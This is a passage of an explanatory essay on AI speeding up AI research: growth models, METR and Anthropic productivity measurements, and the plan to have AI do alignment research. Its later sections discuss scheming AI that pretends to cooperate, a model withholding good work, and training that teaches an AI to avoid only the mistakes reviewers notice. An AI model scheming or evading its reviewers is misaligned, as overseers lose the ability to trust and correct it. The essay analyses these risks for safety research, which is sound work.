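In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating even though people always do some of the work, if two conditions hold. AI has to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, or the human work will limit progress. It also has to become more efficient quickly enough, or a fixed amount of AI labour will have to cover more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but its efficiency grew too slowly. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on the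 ranges chosen for the inputs.

The arithmetic of Amdahl's law applies to software too. Suppose that two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing that step needs, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows down again. A few months of acceleration would therefore be poor evidence that AI's improvement of AI can sustain itself.

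### Engelbart's loop in the same model

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, used the term "indirect" recursive improvement for scientists building better AI with ever better software tools. He did not count this as true self-improvement, because the scientists themselves "remain unenhanced". Engelbart would have disagreed, but the number of people in his loop and the speed of their brains stayed fixed, which makes a large difference to the mathematics.

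Let T be the quality of a team's tools. As before, it grows with cumulative research effort to the power r. Research effort per month is now:

number of people × output per person × share of time not spent learning

The tools could not increase the number of people, and ARC grew only when sponsors and clients paid for more staff.

Better tools raise each person's output, but by less than the tools improve. Suppose output per person grows as T^a, with a between 0 and 1. Each doubling of T then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − 1/r). If a is 1, this is the same as the AI loop, and at an r of 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If a is 0.2, each doubling takes about 55% more time than the last at the same r. The loop accelerates only if a times r is above 1, so with an a of 0.2, r would have to be above 5. That is higher than any of the estimates for software, though Eth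 and Davidson report historical figures of about 5 to 7 for computing hardware.

Nobody measured a at ARC, but it probably falls as tools improve. Tools can remove retyping and searching, but after that, the remaining work is the thinking that Yudkowsky said Engelbart's tools didn't reach. At that point a is close to zero, and if r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 78% longer than the last. Tadepalli similarly argues that a fixed population of researchers can't sustain exponential economic growth if new ideas keep getting harder to find.

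Learning time would slow the team down even if a and r were both high. If people in the earlier favourable case, with an r of 1.2, an a of 1 and a first doubling of 30 days, also needed 14 days to learn each new set of tools before using it, the first three doublings would take 44, 41 and 38 days. Later doublings would keep getting shorter but could never take less than 14 days. The team would still improve very quickly, but it could never complete more than 26 doublings a year, so its growth would approach a steady exponential rate instead of accelerating without limit.

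AI mainly changes the number of researchers, which is constant in Engelbart's loop. In a fully automated AI loop, that number grows as software becomes more efficient, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a laboratory's AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

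Retraining can also improve the thinking itself, which raises *a*. Learning time remains, because each new model has to be trained, but one training run is enough for every copy, whereas everyone at ARC had to learn the keyset separately.

AI laboratories today have both AI and human researchers. The AI workforce can grow with each software improvement, but the number of people who choose problems and check results is still limited, and each of them needs time to learn what a new model can be trusted to do.

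## Measured gains when people build software and AI with AI tools

Growth models of AI research require an estimate of how much AI already helps researchers. Surveys give high figures, such as the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues thought was probably too high. Randomised trials have found much smaller gains, and one found that AI slowed programmers down. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. An engineer who produces four times as much code hasn't necessarily finished a task any sooner, and a laboratory that finishes its tasks sooner won't necessarily speed up its models' improvement by the same amount.

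### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited 16 programmers for a trial of AI tools. All of them regularly contributed to open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and they had worked on those projects for an average of five years.

Each programmer listed jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then determined whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In total, the programmers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each.

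*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

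The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they usually knew which jobs would be long. They were wrong specifically about how AI affected their speed. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

The researchers reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the programmers spent their time. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers (4% of their time), and review and clean up the output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

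The developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, which may be because someone who has worked on a program for five years can fix a bug faster than they can explain it. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. The estimated slowdown is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The design had a big advantage over most studies of AI and programming, which count how much code people produce. The programmers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't look more productive by splitting it into smaller pieces. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a job to take. Counting lines would therefore have shown a large gain, even though AI slowed them down.

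### Why the second trial broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the newcomers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR considered the estimates unreliable for a different reason.

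Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks from the study. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

Leaving out a few jobs like that can hide almost the whole effect. Suppose a programmer has eight jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take two hours each with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the programmer submits only the first eight jobs, the trial shows no gain.

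Other problems made the numbers less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off taking part. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on something else, so they couldn't easily say how long either had taken.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, and that programmers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is likely, but the refusals alone are weak evidence for it, because they show that programmers expected AI to save them a lot of time, and the people in the first trial had expected that too.

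### Speed and value

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers separately about how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast at their tasks. Their median estimates of the increase in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

The gap would arise if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. If that takes one hour instead of ten, the researcher worked ten times as fast, but the dashboard may barely improve the project.

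Even the lower figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

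The respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, at the time of the trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. The two groups were different, so both figures could be right, but the difference between them is another reason to be careful with surveys.

Nobody has yet run a trial like METR's first programming trial on AI research. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR says that an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. It would probably run into the same refusals.

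### Code and output at Anthropic

The best-known company figures come from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how much of its own development Claude now does. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%.

The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it had risen eightfold. Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

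Amdahl's law supports that caution. If an engineer used to spend half the week writing code, and each project still needs the same amount of code and other work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of merged code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has also sped up much of the other work, that engineers now produce more code for each useful result, or, probably, both.

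Some of the new code goes into work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to do that, so the gain was a more reliable service rather than four years of saved labor.

Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most optional extras. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that people misjudge their own speed.

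METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey more sharply. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The March poll had many more respondents, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error if all the respondents share it.

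### Tasks that a computer can score

AI's most impressive gains are on tasks where a program can score the result automatically. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

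The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains the largest models, so the result doesn't mean that Claude can be trained 52 times faster. The comparison with people is more useful, because the AI and the people start from the same code.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that uses Gemini models to write programs. Another program runs and scores each attempt, and the best attempts go into the next round of prompts. The agent found a way to speed up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, even though experts had already worked on the code.

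This is a real improvement loop, since Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training. But total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken about a twentieth of the time. That saves less than a day on a three-month training run. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. At Google's size, that is a lot of computing, but it speeds up AI research very little.

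AlphaEvolve reduced engineers' time by far more than it reduced the model's training time. Google DeepMind reports that optimising this kind of calculation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automatic experiments. These results are from May 2025, so current systems can probably do better.

AI should also be well suited to moving an existing program to another language or machine, as ARC did with NLS. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. They would need to compare them because nobody could read all the new code in time. If an agent produced 500,000 lines in ten days with one engineer supervising, that engineer would have to read one line per second for almost 14 hours a day.

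Nobody has to decide what to build in a rewrite like this, because a finished version already exists. A laboratory looking for a better way to train a model has no such version to copy.

### How fast the models improve

Faster work strengthens the AI improvement loop only if it produces better models sooner. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, staff numbers, computing power and AI use.

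Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the assessment. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

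METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from other developers. Many of the tests are becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes further progress harder to see.

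METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% is right, AI's help added about 0.7 times the old rate of progress under the 1.9 estimate and about 0.3 times under the 1.4 estimate. These two figures would produce quite different forecasts in a growth model.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that it might plausibly have passed that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk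 Report* (2026), agrees that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had predicted a smaller speedup for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer when METR includes models that Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

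The figures for the different measures are far apart:

| What it measures | Change with AI | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, early 2025 | 19% longer | Becker and colleagues | Covers only experts on code they knew well |
| Time per task, late 2025 | 4% shorter for newcomers, 18% for returning programmers | METR | Programmers held back jobs that suited AI |
| Value of a person's work, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | METR | Relies on people's own estimates |
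| Output on the same projects, March 2026 | 4 times | Anthropic | Relies on people's own estimates |
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic | Counts quantity, not usefulness |
| Rate of improvement in models, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Bot Mutiny | Covers well-specified tasks, and AI is not the only cause |

At Anthropic, the amount of code has grown more than estimated output, which has grown more than the rate at which models improve. These figures could all be roughly right, because code is only one part of research and the supply of chips for experiments limits what the extra work can achieve.

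The last row matters most for the argument about AI improving AI, and it is much stronger evidence than anyone has for ARC. But it doesn't give the value of k, because a faster pace in one period doesn't show how much of the gain will carry over to the next.

### Less to memorise, but still a lot to learn

ARC's users had to memorise chords, commands and viewing codes before NLS was worth using. People using AI agents can skip most of that memorising, because they can ask for what they want in ordinary language without knowing which command would do it.

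In METR's first trial, only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The trial also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Either there was little to learn, or learning it took more than 50 hours. METR's later survey slightly supports the second explanation, because people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. But people who like AI may use it for longer and rate it more generously.

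Working out how to tell the system what you want takes time. AlphaEvolve users have to describe the problem, provide a simple starting program, and define how to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing the results.

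Google DeepMind, by contrast, could set up most of its experiments on some 50 open mathematical problems within hours. Those problems had an exact definition of a better answer. A scientist with a less exact goal may need a similar amount of time to learn to use AlphaEvolve as people needed to learn the tools at ARC, although the scientist would spend it on the problem rather than the keyboard.

New models also arrive quickly. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's staff worked with Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. They could instruct all four models in the same way, but had to relearn which jobs they could leave to each one. ARC's staff had a similar complaint about NLS, because new versions kept replacing the ones they had just got used to. The problem is milder with AI, because a programmer can still get work done on the first day by trusting the new model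 no more than the old one.

### Whether AI help reduces what people learn

People need to understand an AI's work to check it, but they may learn less if the AI does the work for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

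The people who used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them themselves.

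Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four people who only had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been better programmers to begin with.

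The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't say whether the difference would last. The assistant was also a chat program based on GPT-4o, an old model by now. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with an agent, because it asks less of them. (In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so METR isn't alone in having trouble with this.)

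A more recent trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), found an effect in the opposite direction. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took afterwards without it, and were still ahead a week later. The two trials are compatible, because a student who asks an AI about a topic still has to read the answer, whereas a programmer who asks for working code can paste it in without reading it.

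*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody can yet tell how far this happens in ordinary work. Researchers can test what people learn in experiments, but only in small groups. Companies have records of millions of users, but the records cover what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. The same gap exists inside AI laboratories. Anthropic knows how much code its engineers merge, but can't tell from that how well they understand the code.

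The people who built NLS at ARC came to understand it by building it, and much of the laboratory's progress was in their skills. Engineers who direct agents may not gain the same understanding. One Anthropic employee, for example, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Reviewing the work

Companies other than Anthropic also face a bottleneck in human code review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming tools, cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks how software teams work, on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times as fast as their output.

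An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly reports a similar problem at a later stage. When programmers submit a change, a server usually builds the program and tests it. The success rate for these attempts has fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, and less of the new code reaches users. Both sets of figures describe ordinary software teams, and AI companies may well do better.

ARC rarely had this difficulty, because its staff tested each tool by using it in their own work. An engineer who receives thousands of lines from an agent has to check them separately. That checking depends most on finding errors in code, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

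AI can take over some of the checking. Anthropic ran its automatic reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, though about two thirds would still have got through.

Engineers may also need to check less as Claude makes fewer mistakes. On the most open-ended programming tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, largely by whether the engineer had needed to correct anything. The measured rate could therefore also rise if engineers checked less carefully and so made fewer corrections.

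### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Choosing among them takes research judgment, which Anthropic considers the main advantage people still have over Claude.

The company tested part of it using real sessions in which a researcher and Claude had investigated a problem together. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only what had happened up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

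These cases were selected because the researchers had chosen badly, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. In a session with only these two kinds of moment, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's choices were bad. The improvement between the two models is more informative because both faced the same cases.

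The test also covers only small decisions within an investigation someone had already chosen. A laboratory's choice of what to work on for the next year is much harder to test, because nobody finds out quickly whether it was right.

Anthropic argues that this may not matter much. Brilliant new ideas in AI come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only had to set the direction and Claude could do the rest, each person could steer far more work, and progress would still speed up. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but progress would still be limited by how many results the people steering can consider in a day.

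So far neither reviewing nor choosing has stopped Anthropic from speeding up. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so people were still involved in that work while the pace roughly doubled. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects people to keep up with the growing workload or AI to take over the checking.

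## The argument for having AI do alignment research

AI is already speeding up capability research, which leaves alignment researchers less time to prepare for each new system. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith fears that capability research will take off while alignment research is held back by "slow, scarce humans", so he wants AI to do alignment research too.

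This plan depends on four claims:

1. AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.
2. People can judge this research more easily than they can produce it.
3. Each aligned system can help to align the next, more capable one.
4. Alignment research speeds up at least as much as capability research.

If alignment research sped up a little less than capability research, developers could still make the plan work by delaying the next system. That would be much harder if people couldn't judge the alignment research, because then they also couldn't tell whether a system was aligned enough to help with its successor.

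### Iterated amplification, step by step

To train a model, developers need some measure of how good its answers are. A program can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can look at two designs for a city's transit system and quickly tell which will work better, and it could take ten years to find out by building one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to build up the measure from easier questions, which they called iterated amplification:

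1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and thinks of smaller questions that would help.
2. Copies of the current AI model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person uses those answers to answer the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the person's final answer directly, without the steps in between.
5. The person starts again with the improved model and can now answer harder questions.

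At first the model answers at random, so the person has to work without its help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. It can then handle the easy parts of slightly harder questions, which the person answers with its help, and the model learns from these answers too.

For the transit system, the person might ask which design costs less, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person has to make value judgments to combine the answers, such as how much risk to accept for a lower price. There is no outside score for a good answer, so the model has to learn these judgments as it learns to do the work.

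Suppose the person always asks five smaller questions. Once the model can copy one person, the person and five copies can do the work of six people. Developers then train the model to copy this group, so the next group does the work of 31 people (one plus five times six), and the two after that do the work of 156 and 781. A real model would copy each group imperfectly and fall short of these numbers. But Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better to learn from.

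Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item will be after as many as 63 shuffles. If the question is where it will be after 20 shuffles, the person is supposed to ask where it will be after ten, and then where an item in that position will be after ten more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a simple program played the part of the person and chose the smaller questions. The method can therefore work if someone knows how to divide up the problem, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't shown whether people could do this for real research.

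Amplification is the closest AI method to Engelbart's bootstrapping. In both, people use their current tools to do something they couldn't do alone, and this gives them better tools for the next round. The main difference is that much of ARC's skill built up in its people, whereas amplification trains the skill into the model. If ARC could have replaced NLS every year with a machine that did whatever the whole laboratory had managed with the last one, losing Bill English to Xerox would have mattered much less.

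### Recursive reward modelling

A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed a related method in which people and their AI helpers judge the work instead of doing it.

In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's work, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and developers train the agent to produce work that the second model rates highly. This fails if the person can't tell good work from bad. In the recursive version, agents trained in one round help the person judge the work of agents in the next round.

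Leike and colleagues imagined training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so simpler agents would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For a research paper, the simpler agents would check whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reported the results accurately.

This only works if judging is easier than doing, so that each helper has a simpler job than the agent it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues thought this was true of many tasks, but not always of those where the answer is just yes or no. Checking such an answer can be as hard as working it out, though it usually gets easier if the agent also has to explain its answer. The person must also check everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel's plot makes sense, the agent isn't rewarded for writing one that does.

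Because people judge only the result, the agent can find methods that neither they nor their helpers would have thought of, but it can also find new ways to get a high score for bad work.

### A minimal researcher and the Superalignment team

In 2022 Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI just capable enough, and just aligned enough, to speed up research on aligning its successors. This was a more modest goal than working out how to align a superintelligence. He called such an AI a minimum viable product, software companies' term for the simplest version worth releasing. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and in many copies.

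Carlsmith argues that building an aligned AI that does alignment research at a human level can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. People might also be able to build the researcher without knowing how to build an aligned superintelligence. He thinks the researcher would be much easier to build, but acknowledges that others dispute this.

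OpenAI adopted the goal in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Leike and the company's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would use AI to help judge work that people found hard to judge, and to search models for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

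The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the last year. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share.

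Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25. The company told Axios that it was integrating the work into its other research teams, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but their account agrees with what Leike said publicly.

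The team's end is very little evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher would work, because the team never got the resources to find out. It did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The episode is more useful as a parallel with ARC, where work for clients also crowded out the research that the loop depended on.

### Useful before it is dangerous

AI is already useful for alignment research. In January 2026, Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all the research code and reading most of the transcripts of models' behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods from Claude agents beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

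But using AI for the hardest parts may not be safe. An AI that could work out how to control a superintelligence would have to understand well how AI systems deceive people, and by then it might be able to deceive people itself. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the plan in the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare, a website on law and security, argues that they haven't settled how hard alignment is or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

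Carlsmith answers that the AI only has to match top human experts. He worries mainly about scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own aims. An AI that does short research tasks may not need long-term aims, and without them it would have little reason to scheme. If it schemed anyway, people could still give it work they could check very thoroughly, though Carlsmith says this idea should scare us. Even perfect checking would catch only bad work and wouldn't reveal good work the AI chose not to do.

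The claim looks right for AI at around human level but is much less certain for AI far above it, which is why the plan relies on each system to help make the next one safe.

### Judging research without a quick test

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leike said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Carlsmith thinks this depends on the kind of research. Some alignment work can be scored simply, for example by measuring how often a model flatters its users. Other work is more like ordinary science, where people may disagree about what an experiment means but can run another one. He is fairly optimistic about having AI do both kinds.

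He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as identifying new dangers or deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. People can only think and argue about these questions, and in fields like philosophy they often disagree for centuries.

According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a 2025 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the most likely cause of disaster is "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Even if an AI isn't scheming, it could cause a disaster by producing a convincing solution that doesn't work, if a laboratory then relies on it.

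Even if an AI like this were just as bad at capability research, it could still help people build a superintelligence, because capability research has better tests. If nine out of ten of its ideas for faster training are worthless, engineers can try all ten and keep the one that works, but they may never find out which of its ten arguments that a model is safe is the good one.

Training can make this worse, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Suppose an AI makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 90 of them. If developers train it on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid those 90 but keeps making the other 10. The reviewers now see hardly any mistakes, so they may trust the AI more than they should.

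Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test's file name and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

There are several replies, none of them complete. AI could help people check AI work by splitting up the task or by debating the work's flaws in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this can make up for a very large gap in knowledge. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, however many debates they heard. But experts checking work at their own level have a much easier job, and Leike expects that they can read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does.

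People can judge how an AI works as well as what it produces. They might train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this prediction without some other way to judge the answers.

Leike thinks that alignment researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions that need research judgment, so AI could still speed up most of the work. He admits that his team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight of hard, fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and didn't really know why. Anthropic had its automated researchers work on failures that have public benchmarks, partly because it is harder to game an objective score than to fool a person.

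People can therefore already judge a lot of alignment research, perhaps most of it by volume. They are worst at the final step, deciding whether the next system is safe, and the plan works only if they get that right every time.

### Errors passed from one system to the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a series of agents. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. At each step, people and agents combine their evidence to estimate how likely the next agent is to be scheming. If every step is sound, the series can reach any level of capability, much like a proof by induction.

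One bad step could spoil all the later ones. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%.

This assumes that nobody ever corrects an earlier mistake. Leike and colleagues left open in 2018 whether mistakes would grow or shrink from one agent to the next. That question is like asking whether k is below 1, except that here people want the mistakes to die out.

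Science usually corrects its mistakes. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Nobody was harmed in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on having time to correct their mistakes, because developers who wrongly conclude that an AI is safe may release it before anyone notices the error.

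Many studies don't help much if they all share the same flaw. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and researchers give it ten tests. An honest model passes them all, while a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets a scheming model pass, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 9%.

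Copies of one model are especially likely to share flaws. A reader commenting on Leike's essay points out that human science can correct itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Human researchers share assumptions too, so some of this problem would remain without AI. Developers could use another company's model to review the work, although models trained on similar text may miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have less to read and fewer hidden connections to find.

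Leike is reassured that the models are changing gradually, because developers can adjust their safeguards as they go. This works well for problems they can see, but it doesn't help with one that stays hidden through several generations of models.

### Keeping pace with capability research

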